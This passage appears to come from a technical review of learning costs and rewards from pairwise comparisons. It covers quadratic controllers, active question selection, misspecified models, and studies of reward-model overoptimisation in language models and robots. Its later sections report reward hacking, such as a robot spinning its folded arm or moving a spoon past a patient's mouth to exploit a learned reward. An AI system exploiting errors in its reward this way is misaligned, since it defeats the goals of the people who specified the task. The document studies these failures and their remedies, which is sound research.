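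### Forty comparisons against 300

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested two ways of choosing questions for a controller with a quadratic cost. Krupa and colleagues had earlier needed hundreds of comparisons to learn a controller better than those that produced the training trajectories. The new experiment used the same three masses on springs. A formula again determined the preferred motion in each pair, but this time the preferred motion was the one with the shorter settling time (the time until the masses stay close to their targets). Ties were broken by lower peak force.

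Both strategies began with 20 labelled pairs of trajectories, produced by ten controllers with random weights. They then added one comparison in each of 20 rounds and refitted the cost function after each.

The *pool-based* strategy chose from 280 unlabelled pairs, which the same ten controllers had produced. It gave each pair the score

$$\big(0.5-|p-0.5|\big)\,(D+d),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first trajectory wins, $D$ is the distance from the pair to the nearest labelled pair, and $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories. The first factor is largest when the model cannot predict the answer. On its own it would favour pairs of almost identical trajectories, which are uncertain under any cost and teach the model little. The distance $d$ counteracts this. For example, two identical trajectories with $p=0.5$ and $D=2$ score 1, while a pair with $p=0.7$, $D=2$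 and $d=3$ scores 1.5. Identical trajectories can still score well if they are far from all the labelled pairs, because the formula adds the distances instead of multiplying them. El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried several formulas and found that this one gave the best results here.

The *query-synthesis* strategy created new trajectories. In each round it picked a starting state far from all earlier ones, then ran the latest learned controller and one chosen at random from a growing collection. The judge compared the results, and the newly fitted controller joined the collection. This strategy tests the learned controller directly, but it has no mechanism for seeking out different kinds of motion. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that it can get stuck.

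Using 200 new starting states, they compared both results with a controller fitted to all 300 pairs (the initial 20 plus the whole pool).

| Controller | Labelled pairs | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| Pool-based | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 starts |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 starts |

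The pool-based controller matched the 300-pair controller with less than a seventh of the comparisons. The query-synthesis controller was about 8% slower on average. In 61 of its 98 wins, it settled in the same time but used less force, so a judge who cared only about speed would have preferred it less often.

The cost has up to 45 unknown weights, so 40 yes-or-no answers could not have determined them all. The controllers worked well anyway, but an engineer who wants to interpret the weights would need many more answers.

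Part of the saving comes from extra information that real people would have to supply. In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost from two different starting points, which gave two candidate controllers. They ran both from ten fixed starting states and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time, which is the judge's own criterion. Both strategies did better than randomly chosen questions when compared on the same ten states, but the 200-start test did not include random choice, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the questions.

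El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a person would have to choose between the two candidates in every round. One extra comparison per round would raise the total from 40 to 60. Comparing the candidates from all ten starting states would raise it to 240, not far below the 300 comparisons the method was meant to avoid.

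## Simulated tests: when the assumed form is right and when it is wrong

In a simulation, the researcher writes the simulated judge's cost function and hides it from the learning method. The researcher can then compare the learned weights with the true ones and score the chosen option by its true cost, which isn't possible with a human judge. The researcher also decides whether the judge's cost function fits the assumed form, which helps separate the effect of a wrong assumption from the effect of too little data.

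### A judge with a quadratic cost

The first study by Krupa and colleagues, with three masses on springs, is the favourable case because both the judge and the fitted model used a quadratic cost. With 1,000 comparisons, the fit correctly predicted 99.8% of new answers, and the controller's hidden cost was 1.3% above that of a controller with the true matrices. Most of the gain came from the first 400 comparisons, which gave 99.4% and 4.3%.

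The highest cost among the 200 test runs fell even more than the average cost. With costs scaled so that the average under the true matrices is 1, the highest was 10.5 with random matrices and 4.4 with matrices learned from 1,000 comparisons. It was also 4.4 with the true matrices.

A perfect fit to the training answers was a poor guide to the controller's performance. With 24 unknown weights, the method reproduced all 20 answers in the smallest training set, yet the resulting controller's cost was 35.5% too high.

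Some test questions almost certainly repeated training questions, which makes the accuracy on test pairs look better than it should, as do the easy pairs and the choice of the best of 20 fits. Krupa and colleagues drew their 1,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs from only 50 trajectories, which form just 1,225 different pairs. The controller runs began from new random states and don't have this problem, so the 1.3% is more convincing than the 99.8%.

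The controller worked even though the learned matrices did not necessarily resemble the true ones, which had weights of 40 on each position, 5 on each velocity and 0.2 on each force. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the 50 trajectories, and many different matrices produce the same or nearly the same order.

### A judge who wants the machine to settle quickly

In the second study, the judge preferred whichever motion settled sooner. A motion counted as settled once the combined distance of the three masses from their targets fell to 0.1 or less and stayed there. If two motions settled at the same step, the judge chose the one with the lower peak force. Krupa and colleagues removed the limits on force, so a controller could make the masses settle sooner by applying more force.

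No quadratic cost matches this judge. A motion that stays at a distance of 0.11 for one extra step loses to one that has already reached 0.09, even though the squared distances, 0.0121 and 0.0081, hardly differ. Krupa and colleagues still fitted a quadratic cost. They also ran the study without the rule about force, leaving out the pairs that tied.

| Comparisons used | New answers predicted | Settling time, median (longest) | Average peak force | Settling time without the force rule | Peak force without the force rule |
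|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random matrices) | 83.2% | 10 (21) | 0.52 | 10 (21) | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 (over 30) | 0.51 | 10 (16) | 1.53 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 (14) | 3.21 | 7 (9) | 3.06 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 (17) | 2.38 | 5 (9) | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 (11) | 2.38 | 5 (6) | 6.38 |

The fit from 20 comparisons predicted the judge's answers better than random matrices did, but its controller took a median of 16 steps to settle, compared with 10 for random matrices. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the worse controller. When the number of comparisons rose from 400 to 1,000, the longest settling time fell from 17 steps to 11, even though accuracy dropped slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

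Accuracy on the training answers was 95.2% with 1,000 comparisons, compared with 100% in the first study. This shows that the assumed form was wrong, because the simulated judge made no mistakes and a model of the right form could have reproduced every answer. With a real person, the misses could equally be due to careless answers, and the engineer would have no simple way to tell the difference.

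The rule about force made the mismatch worse. This judge would accept any increase in force to settle one step sooner, but prefers less force when settling times are equal. A quadratic cost trades distance against force at a fixed rate, so the pairs with equal settling times raise the weight on force and slow the controller even where the judge would want speed. Without those pairs, the controller learned from 1,000 comparisons had a median settling time of 5 steps and pushed more than twice as hard.

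Random matrices are also a weak baseline. The training motions, which came from a different type of controller, had a median settling time of 6 steps. None of the learned controllers matched that median under the force rule, but 400 comparisons were enough to beat it when the rule was absent.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues later used the same kind of judge. After 40 comparisons, 20 random and 20 chosen by their question-selection strategies, their learned controllers settled faster than the ten controllers that had generated the first motions. A quadratic cost can therefore be useful even when it cannot represent the judge's preferences, although their procedure also used the judge's own criterion to choose between candidate fits.

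Preferences based on settling time alone violate the quadratic form but are still convex. If two motions have both settled by step 8, any mixture of them has too, because at every later step it lies between two positions close to the target. For any finite list of motions, some convex cost therefore agrees with all the untied comparisons. An input-convex network might have fitted this judge better than a quadratic cost. Krupa and colleagues mention such networks as an option but tested only quadratic costs.

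The rule about force makes the judge's preferences non-convex. Suppose one motion settles at step 5 with a peak force of 4, and another settles at step 8 with a peak force of 1. Averaging the two may give a motion that settles only at step 8 with a peak force of 2.5, which the judge would rank below both.

### A judge with two best options

Suppose a judge compares five settings of a machine, numbered −2 to 2, and the true cost of setting $x$ is $(x^2-1)^2$. The judge then has two separate favourites, −1 and 1.

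| Setting | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The five settings form ten pairs. Two pairs are ties (−2 with 2, and −1 with 1). In six others, a middle setting (−1, 0 or 1) beats an outer one (−2 or 2). In the remaining two, −1 and 1 each beat 0.

A convex quadratic cost is lower at whichever setting is closer to its centre $a$, so it predicts that −1 beats 0 only if $a$ is below −0.5, and that 1 beats 0 only if $a$ is above 0.5. With $a$ between those values, it gets both pairs wrong and the other six right. Moving $a$ below −0.5 corrects the first pair, but −2 is then closer to the centre than 1 is, so the cost wrongly predicts that −2 beats 1. Similarly, moving $a$ above 0.5 corrects the second pair, but the cost then wrongly predicts that 2 beats −1. Therefore, no convex quadratic gets more than six pairs right.

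A general convex cost can rank seven of the eight pairs correctly. For example, $\max(-4(x+1),\,x+1)$ gives the five settings costs of 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its only mistake is to rank 0 ahead of 1. No convex cost can rank all eight correctly, because its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1, so it cannot be higher at 0 than at both. An unrestricted function can rank all eight correctly by equaling the true cost.

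| Learned cost | Pairs right, out of 8 | Setting chosen | True cost of that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic centred at 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic centred at −0.6 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| $\max(-4(x+1),\,x+1)$ | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| $(x^2-1)^2$ | 8 | −1 or 1 | 0 |

The two quadratics are equally accurate, but the first picks the worst of the three middle settings and the second picks one of the best.

The usual fitting method leads to the first. If all eight questions are equally common and the judge never errs, the answers are symmetric around 0, and so is the quadratic that minimises the cross-entropy loss. That quadratic, about $0.79x^2$, gives only a 31% probability that the judge will choose 1 over 0, although the judge always does. More answers in the same proportions would not change the fit.

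Minimizing the same loss also fails to produce the convex cost that gets seven pairs right. If the cost of 0 exceeds that of −1 by some amount, convexity requires the cost of 1 to exceed that of 0 by at least as much. The second difference adds more to the loss than the first removes. The best convex fit therefore gives −1, 0 and 1 equal costs and predicts even odds for each pair of them. Leaving the shape of the convex cost free avoids a confident mistake here, but a search over the fit could return any of the three points.

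### A non-convex judge for hospital plans

*Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* tests a convex quadratic cost on a larger problem, assigning COVID-19 patients to medical facilities. In place of a person, Masti and colleagues used a formula based on five features of an assignment plan: the load on the first existing facility, the load on the last one, the load on temporary facilities, the largest number of patients sent from one county to one facility, and the total demand served.

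The formula was a *Rosenbrock function*, which has a low, curved valley. With two features, it is

$$R(u_1,u_2)=100\,(u_2-u_1^2)^2+(1-u_1)^2.$$

The formula's value is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), but 6.5 halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). A judge who used this formula would find the compromise worse than either extreme, which no convex cost allows. The researchers added the plan's original cost, which covers travel and the opening of temporary facilities, to this value. They also shifted the features slightly with the context, so that the same plan could be more acceptable in some circumstances than in others.

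They trained the network on comparisons from 26 contexts and tested it on 52. A context counted as a win for the learned cost if its plan had a lower combined score than the plan that minimised the original cost alone. They reversed some of the training answers to imitate mistakes. Each entry in the table is an average over seven repetitions.

| Training pairs | No answers reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
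|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 48.4 of 52 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| 896 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| 1,344 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

The smallest training set had about 17 comparisons per training context, yet the learned cost won in almost every test context. Reversing a tenth of the answers did not visibly reduce the wins, but reversing 30% of the answers in the smallest set reduced them to about a third of the contexts. Gaps of several wins in the table may be due to chance, since with 1,344 pairs the method won fewer contexts when 20% of the answers were reversed than when 30% were.

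A win is easy to achieve because the competing plan ignores the Rosenbrock part of the judge's score. The learned cost wins if its plan improves on that one by any amount, so the number of wins doesn't show how close it came to the best possible plan. The training plans were also variations on the plan with the lowest original cost. If they covered only a short stretch of the valley, a quadratic could approximate the judge's score well there.

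The quality of the answers affected both the number and the size of the gains. With 448 pairs and 10% of answers reversed, the learned plans improved the Rosenbrock score in most contexts, but the results varied widely between repetitions and were occasionally losses. With 1,344 correct answers, the average gain was positive in every context, and the original cost increased less.

The study shows that a convex quadratic cost can improve decisions for a judge whose own cost function is not convex. It did not compare this cost with a neural reward model or any other learned cost, so it does not measure how much the restriction to a convex quadratic form worsened the decisions.

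### Linear rewards against Gaussian processes

Few experiments directly compare types of function. Most of these test a linear reward against a more flexible function, and in many of them each method selects its own questions, so the methods learn from different comparisons.

In 2020, Bıyık, Huynh, Kochenderfer and Sadigh compared a linear reward to a Gaussian process in two robot simulators. They added a third simulator in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023). They used a formula with random errors to generate answers to up to 200 questions. The formula's reward was linear in the features in one version and a polynomial of degree two in the other. They repeated each experiment five times.

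| Simulated task | Features | Linear true reward | Degree-two true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing an object into a basket | 2 | Linear model learned faster, Gaussian process caught up | Gaussian process better |
| Driving near another car | 4 | Linear model learned faster, Gaussian process caught up | Gaussian process better |
| Swimming | 10 | Linear model still ahead after 200 questions | Gaussian process better |

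Assuming a linear form reduced the number of questions needed when the true reward was linear, and this advantage lasted longer with more features. When the true reward was not linear, accuracy varied greatly from run to run, depending on how well a linear function happened to approximate it.

The tests left out an obvious competitor, a quadratic model, which would have had exactly the right form for the second version. A *convex* quadratic cost would usually have had the wrong form, because the researchers drew each coefficient of the polynomial from a normal distribution centred on zero, so each squared feature was as likely to raise the reward as to lower it. A convex cost requires every squared feature to lower the reward or leave it unchanged, which happens at most a quarter of the time with two features and less than once in a thousand times with ten.

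In 2020 the four researchers also ran the contest with ten people, who taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, then compared pairs of shots. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can never rank a middle target highest.

| Model, after 15 questions | New answers predicted | Rating of the robot's best shot, out of 9 |
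|---|---|---|
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |

The first two rows have the same accuracy but quite different ratings. As in the example with five settings, two models that predict equally well can lead to choices of different quality. The accuracies are rough because each person answered only five test questions.

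### Where the ranking should change

A standard large-sample approximation explains why the better model depends on the number of answers. When a model with $k$ unknowns is fitted to $n$ noisy answers, imprecise estimates add about $k/(2n)$ to its cross-entropy on each new answer. If the model's form is wrong, that adds a further amount $B$, which does not shrink with more data.

With ten features, a linear reward has 10 unknowns. Adding every square and product brings the total to 65. If the larger model has the right form, it predicts better once

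$$\frac{65}{2n}<\frac{10}{2n}+B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{55}{2B}.$$

For scale, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69 per answer. If the linear form adds 0.05 to the loss per answer, the larger model overtakes it at about 550 answers. If it adds 0.01, the larger model overtakes it at about 2,750. If the linear form is exactly right, the larger model never overtakes it.

The formula needs many more answers than unknowns, so it does not apply directly to a neural network with thousands of weights. It also concerns only predictions, and a model that predicts slightly worse may still choose a better option.

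### Linear rewards against neural networks

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, compared neural and linear reward models in a task where the program tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and learning which one the judge prefers. The judge's reward was either $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ or $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a hidden list of weights. In the main experiments, each round offered five options with five features each. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units.

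Over 20 repetitions, the neural methods had lower *regret* than three linear ones on both rewards. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen options fell short of the best available. The linear methods' regret grew at a steady rate, which means they never learned to pick the best option.

These two rewards were especially hard to fit with a linear model because both give $x$ and $-x$ the same value, whereas a linear reward gives them opposite values. The features were random numbers between −1 and 1, so $x$ and $-x$ were equally likely to appear. If the pairs had also been chosen at random, the best linear fit would have been zero for every option, however many answers the judge gave.

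The first reward is also a quadratic function of the features, so a model with the 15 squares and products of the five features could represent it exactly. Verma and colleagues did not test such a model. A convex quadratic cost would fail here, because this judge likes options at either extreme and dislikes those in the middle. The experiment therefore shows that a linear form can fail completely, but not that a neural network is needed. Verma and colleagues argue that Gaussian processes are too limited for very complex rewards, but they did not test one.

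*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) used a similar set-up with 20 features and ten options per round. Its neural method had lower average regret than the competing methods on square, sine and cosine rewards. On a second measure, the gap between the best option and the one the method would choose, its lead was less consistent but held for the square and sine rewards.

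A network that can represent the true reward may still learn the wrong one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a systematic study of this problem, found that errors in the answers, information hidden from the model, and irrelevant features that correlate with the judge's choices can all make it worse. A fixed form with a short list of well-chosen features excludes most irrelevant features, but also any relevant ones the engineer forgot.

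### Letting the data choose the form

Some recent evidence comes from numerical ratings, which carry more information than comparisons. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, simulated judges who combine scores on several criteria into an overall score. Some judges used a weighted sum, *Leontief* judges used only the lowest score, and *Cobb–Douglas* judges raised each score to a power and multiplied the results.

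A weighted sum cannot reproduce a Leontief judge's rankings. Suppose three research papers score (2, 2), (5, 1) and (1, 5) for soundness and originality. The judge gives the first an overall score of 2 and the others 1. A weighted sum ranks the first above the second only if originality has more than three times the weight of soundness, and above the third only if soundness has more than three times the weight of originality, so no positive weights can do both.

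Kitch and Shah prove that for some judges who always prefer higher scores, the best linear fit, even with interactions between criteria, does no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor.

The paper's method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. It penalizes both errors in fitting the ratings and departures from a linear function, and sets the balance between the two by testing on ratings held out from the fit. It was about as accurate as linear regression with linear judges and much more accurate with the other two types. It also matched or beat neural networks and tree-based models restricted by the same assumption about higher scores.

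This suggests a way to avoid choosing between a rigid and a flexible form in advance. Bıyık and colleagues propose something similar for comparisons, in which the program would track how likely the reward is to be linear and choose its questions accordingly, but they leave it for future work.

The two non-linear judges also have convex preferences. The negative of a Leontief score is a maximum of linear functions, and the negative logarithm of a Cobb–Douglas score is a weighted sum of negative logarithms. Both are convex, so a convex cost can rank options exactly as either judge does. None of the contests, including Kitch and Shah's, tested a convex model, so none compared a convex quadratic cost with a neural reward model.

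## What happens when the learned function is optimised

The option with the lowest learned cost may be unlike any that people compared, so the learned function's high accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that people would like that option.

### The loss from a wrong ideal point

If nothing restricts the options, minimising a learned quadratic cost returns the estimated ideal point $\hat a$. Suppose the person's true cost is $f(x)=(x-a)^\top M(x-a)$. Its lowest value is 0, so acting on the estimate loses

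$$f(\hat a)-f(a)=(\hat a-a)^\top M(\hat a-a).$$

This loss is the squared weighted distance between the two points, so halving the error quarters the loss. If a drinker's ideal is one teaspoon of sugar and three centilitres of milk, with a weight of 4 on sugar and 1 on milk, an estimate of 1.1 teaspoons and 3.2 centilitres gives a loss of 0.08. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the drinker would choose the true ideal over the estimate just 52% of the time.

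The matrix in the formula is the true one, so errors in the learned weights matter here only if they shift the estimated ideal point. Under constraints, they can matter even when the ideal point is known exactly. Suppose a drinker with the same weights has an ideal of (2, 2), but a café allows only two units of sugar and milk in total. The best permitted coffee is (1.6, 0.4), with a cost of 3.2. A designer who knows the ideal but has swapped the two weights would serve (0.4, 1.6), with a cost of 10.4.

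The same difficulty arises in control, because the machine cannot jump to its target and the weights determine the path it takes there. This is how a cost that Krupa and colleagues fitted to 20 comparisons could predict over 90% of new answers and still make the machine settle more slowly than random weights did.

Constraints also offer protection, because the controller enforces its limits on states and forces separately from the learned cost. If its model of the machine is accurate, no error in the cost can make it plan to break those limits. The controller does not enforce stability in this way, and a convex cost does not guarantee it. In an earlier example, the convex stage cost $4s^2-2su+u^2$ made a one-step controller move the machine from position 4 to position 8. Repeating the optimisation moves it to 16, then 32, although each action is optimal under the cost.

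### What convexity guarantees

Suppose a search stops at $x$, but some permitted option $z$ has a lower cost. If the permitted set is convex, every point between them is also permitted, and

$$f\big(x+t(z-x)\big)\le(1-t)f(x)+tf(z)<f(x),\qquad 0<t\le1.$$

Some points arbitrarily close to $x$ are therefore better than $x$, so an option that no small step improves is the best overall.

Planes that touch a convex cost from below also let a solver prove how close it is to the best option. For the cost $(s-2)^2$ on zero to four teaspoons, the plane at 2.1 teaspoons shows that no coffee has a cost more than 0.42 below that of the coffee with 2.1 teaspoons. Adding the plane at 1.9 reduces this bound to 0.02.

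Unrestricted ReLU networks can also be minimised exactly, but this takes a lot of computation. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* that the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every hidden unit, which becomes impractical as the network grows. An input-convex network can be minimised with a linear program, which needs no such variables. This advantage can disappear when the network is part of a larger problem in which a higher output would help, because the linear program may then overstate the output.

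All these guarantees apply only to the learned cost. In the admissions example, a solver could certify that the applicant who minimises this cost has a verbal score of 158 out of 170, even though the department would prefer someone with 170.

### How a quadratic cost extrapolates

A quadratic cost has the same curvature everywhere, so the options that people compared also determine its shape far from those options. Suppose a phone buyer always wants longer battery life, but each extra day matters half as much as the one before. The buyer's costs for zero, one and two extra days are 4, 2 and 1. The quadratic through these points is $0.5s^2-2.5s+4$, where $s$ is the number of extra days. It gives five extra days the same cost as none, although the buyer's true cost there is only 0.125. Its minimum is at 2.5 extra days, so a designer who minimised it would choose too short a battery life.

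The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If liking rises almost in a straight line over the coffees that people tasted, the fitted curvature is close to zero and the estimated ideal is far from any of those coffees. With fitted milk terms of $0.05m^2-m$, the estimated ideal is ten centilitres of milk, even if nobody tasted a coffee with more than two. If drinkers start to dislike milk sharply at four centilitres, the true cost is not quadratic, so the loss formula can't be used to show that the loss is small.

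Input-convex networks avoid some erratic behaviour outside the data. In a small demonstration, *Odd-DC* (2025) fits two networks to samples of $x^2+y^2$ from a disk. The ordinary network oscillates outside the disk, while the input-convex one continues smoothly. Its predictions there can still be inaccurate, because a ReLU network eventually continues in straight lines and, far enough from the data, underestimates a cost that grows with the square of distance.

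### How a search finds overrated options

Optimising a learned reward selects for favourable errors as well as quality, even when the errors are independent of the true reward. If the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal spread, an option that scores 3 above average is on average only 1.5 above average in true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that such errors alone make the true gain smaller than the learned reward predicts but never reverse it. A reversal requires other kinds of error, such as errors that grow as the search leaves the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a network may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

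Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-N*, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With more optimisation, the large model's score, treated as the true reward, first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

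For best-of-N, the true gain followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers away from the language model's usual ones. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Distance grows slowly with $N$, from 2.4 at 1,000 answers to 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they changed the formula's last factor to $\alpha-\beta\log d$.

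Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the models barely beat chance. Because the judge was a network, the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Training a language model directly on comparisons does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model.

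### Rewards that learn the wrong cause

Tien and colleagues trained reward networks on 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

| Task | New comparisons predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
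| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, which earned a learned reward of 45, compared with 3 for the robot trained on the true reward. High speed was weakly correlated with success in the training data, and the robot reached speeds far beyond the range in that data.

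In the feeding task, nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance when it should have rewarded a distance close to zero. The signed distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth.

Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

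### Accurate models and failing planners

In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Bakshi and Bose measured the same problem in a planner that searches at every step. The planner starts with the actions planned by a policy that imitates demonstrations, and draws 256 variations on them. A network trained on comparisons scores the variations, and the planner takes a weighted average of them and carries out its first action. "Hard" search puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring variations. The table gives true returns, so higher is better.

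| Task and comparisons | Imitation policy | Hard search, true reward | Hard search, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 980 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 1,090 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 436 |

The network trained on one person's answers predicted 97% of held-out answers, the highest accuracy of all, yet the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The person could not tell which option was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ranked every pair by true return, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner needed the order of close options, which the person could not supply. Search was sometimes harmful, but in a window-opening task it helped with every number of comparisons tested.

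The useful measure was how well the network ranked the planner's own candidates. On the drawer task with 500 synthetic comparisons, held-out accuracy was 88%, but the correlation between learned and true return across those candidates was only 0.07.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far the true gain can fall short of the predicted one. Let $w_i$ be the weight on candidate $i$, scaled so that equal weighting gives 1, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's errors across the candidates. Then

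$$|\text{true gain}-\text{predicted gain}|\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}.$$

If the search picks only the top candidate, the square root becomes $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 16 for 256 candidates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above average. A gain is then certain only if the errors' spread is below about 0.18 of the scores' spread. This threshold assumes the worst case, in which the errors inflate the score of exactly the candidate that the search picks.

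### When picking the best of N remains safe

Real errors are often kinder than the worst case. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact formula for the average true quality of the selected answer:

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Here $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile $u$. With 64 answers, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so the reward model's accuracy in that range matters much more than its average accuracy. If $Q$ never falls as the score rises, generating more answers never lowers the average quality of the selected answer.

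The errors in the learned scores determine whether the true quality of the chosen answer eventually falls as the number of answers grows. If the errors are independent of true quality and normally distributed, more answers keep helping. If very large errors are common enough, choosing the highest-scoring answer eventually becomes no better than picking at random, because the highest scores are no longer related to quality. It can become worse than random if the errors are largest for bad answers.

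Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of answers to questions in several subjects. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 answers, so they could not have detected a decline that starts at 1,000 answers. They advise against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

Results for robot actions are similarly mixed. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, added deliberate errors to the simulator that scored a robot's candidate actions. Across 60 cases, choosing from 75 candidates instead of taking one raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it reached 49.8%. But success fell sharply on some tasks. When the task was to hand over a soda, it fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75.

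The safe number of answers also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures how often the selected answer beats a typical one. If the learned reward agrees with the true one on most typical pairs, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal by this measure. Too large an $N$ can still do harm, so the paper gives a version that penalises moving away from typical answers, and its performance provably does not decline as $N$ grows.

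More comparisons allow a harder search, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain in a simplified model grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with a large reward model as the judge, fit this pattern well between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which $\sqrt{\log m}$ rises by only 40%. The theory also implies that $N$ can grow roughly in proportion to $m$.

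*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a harsher result for much more capable systems. If optimising an unrelated objective would usually leave the world far worse than it is now, then making unlimited optimisation safe takes an impractical amount of information about people's preferences. Limited optimisation can still be both safe and useful. The assumption is plausible for a system that can reshape its surroundings, but not for a machine that adjusts sugar and milk.

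### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train several networks and lower an option's score where they disagree. On the drawer task, with synthetic comparisons, this raised Bakshi and Bose's hard-search return from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With the person's answers, the drawer opened in only one run. Networks trained on the same answers share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, and that training several reward models is often too expensive.

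Penalties on unfamiliar behaviour have had mixed results. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on distance from the original language model acted like early stopping and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance. Tien and colleagues used a second network to penalise unfamiliar behaviour, and performance got worse because the robot could exploit that network too. A fixed boundary is harder to exploit. In an engine design problem, *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) found that the optimum of a neural model lay where there were no data, and fixed this by restricting the search to weighted averages of the training points.

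Bakshi and Bose also tried limiting the search according to how well the network ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. When the network was checked against rankings based on true returns, this kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, partly because the method searched very little. It did not search at all with the network trained on the person's answers. When the same person ranked the 100 pairs instead, the method relied too heavily on the network and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs.

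The best evidence is for collecting fresh comparisons. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on motions that the planner had produced. The drawer return rose from 504 to 834. When they also penalised disagreement, it reached 975, compared with 898 for the imitation policy. The answers were synthetic, and each result comes from only ten runs. A person may find such motions as hard to tell apart as the 55 pairs above.

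### Do convex costs escape the problem?

Convexity alone would not have prevented the feeding robot's error. A cost equal to the signed distance from the mouth is linear and therefore convex, but it keeps decreasing past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A quadratic cost with its ideal point fixed at the mouth would have prevented the error, but only because the engineer supplied the right target.

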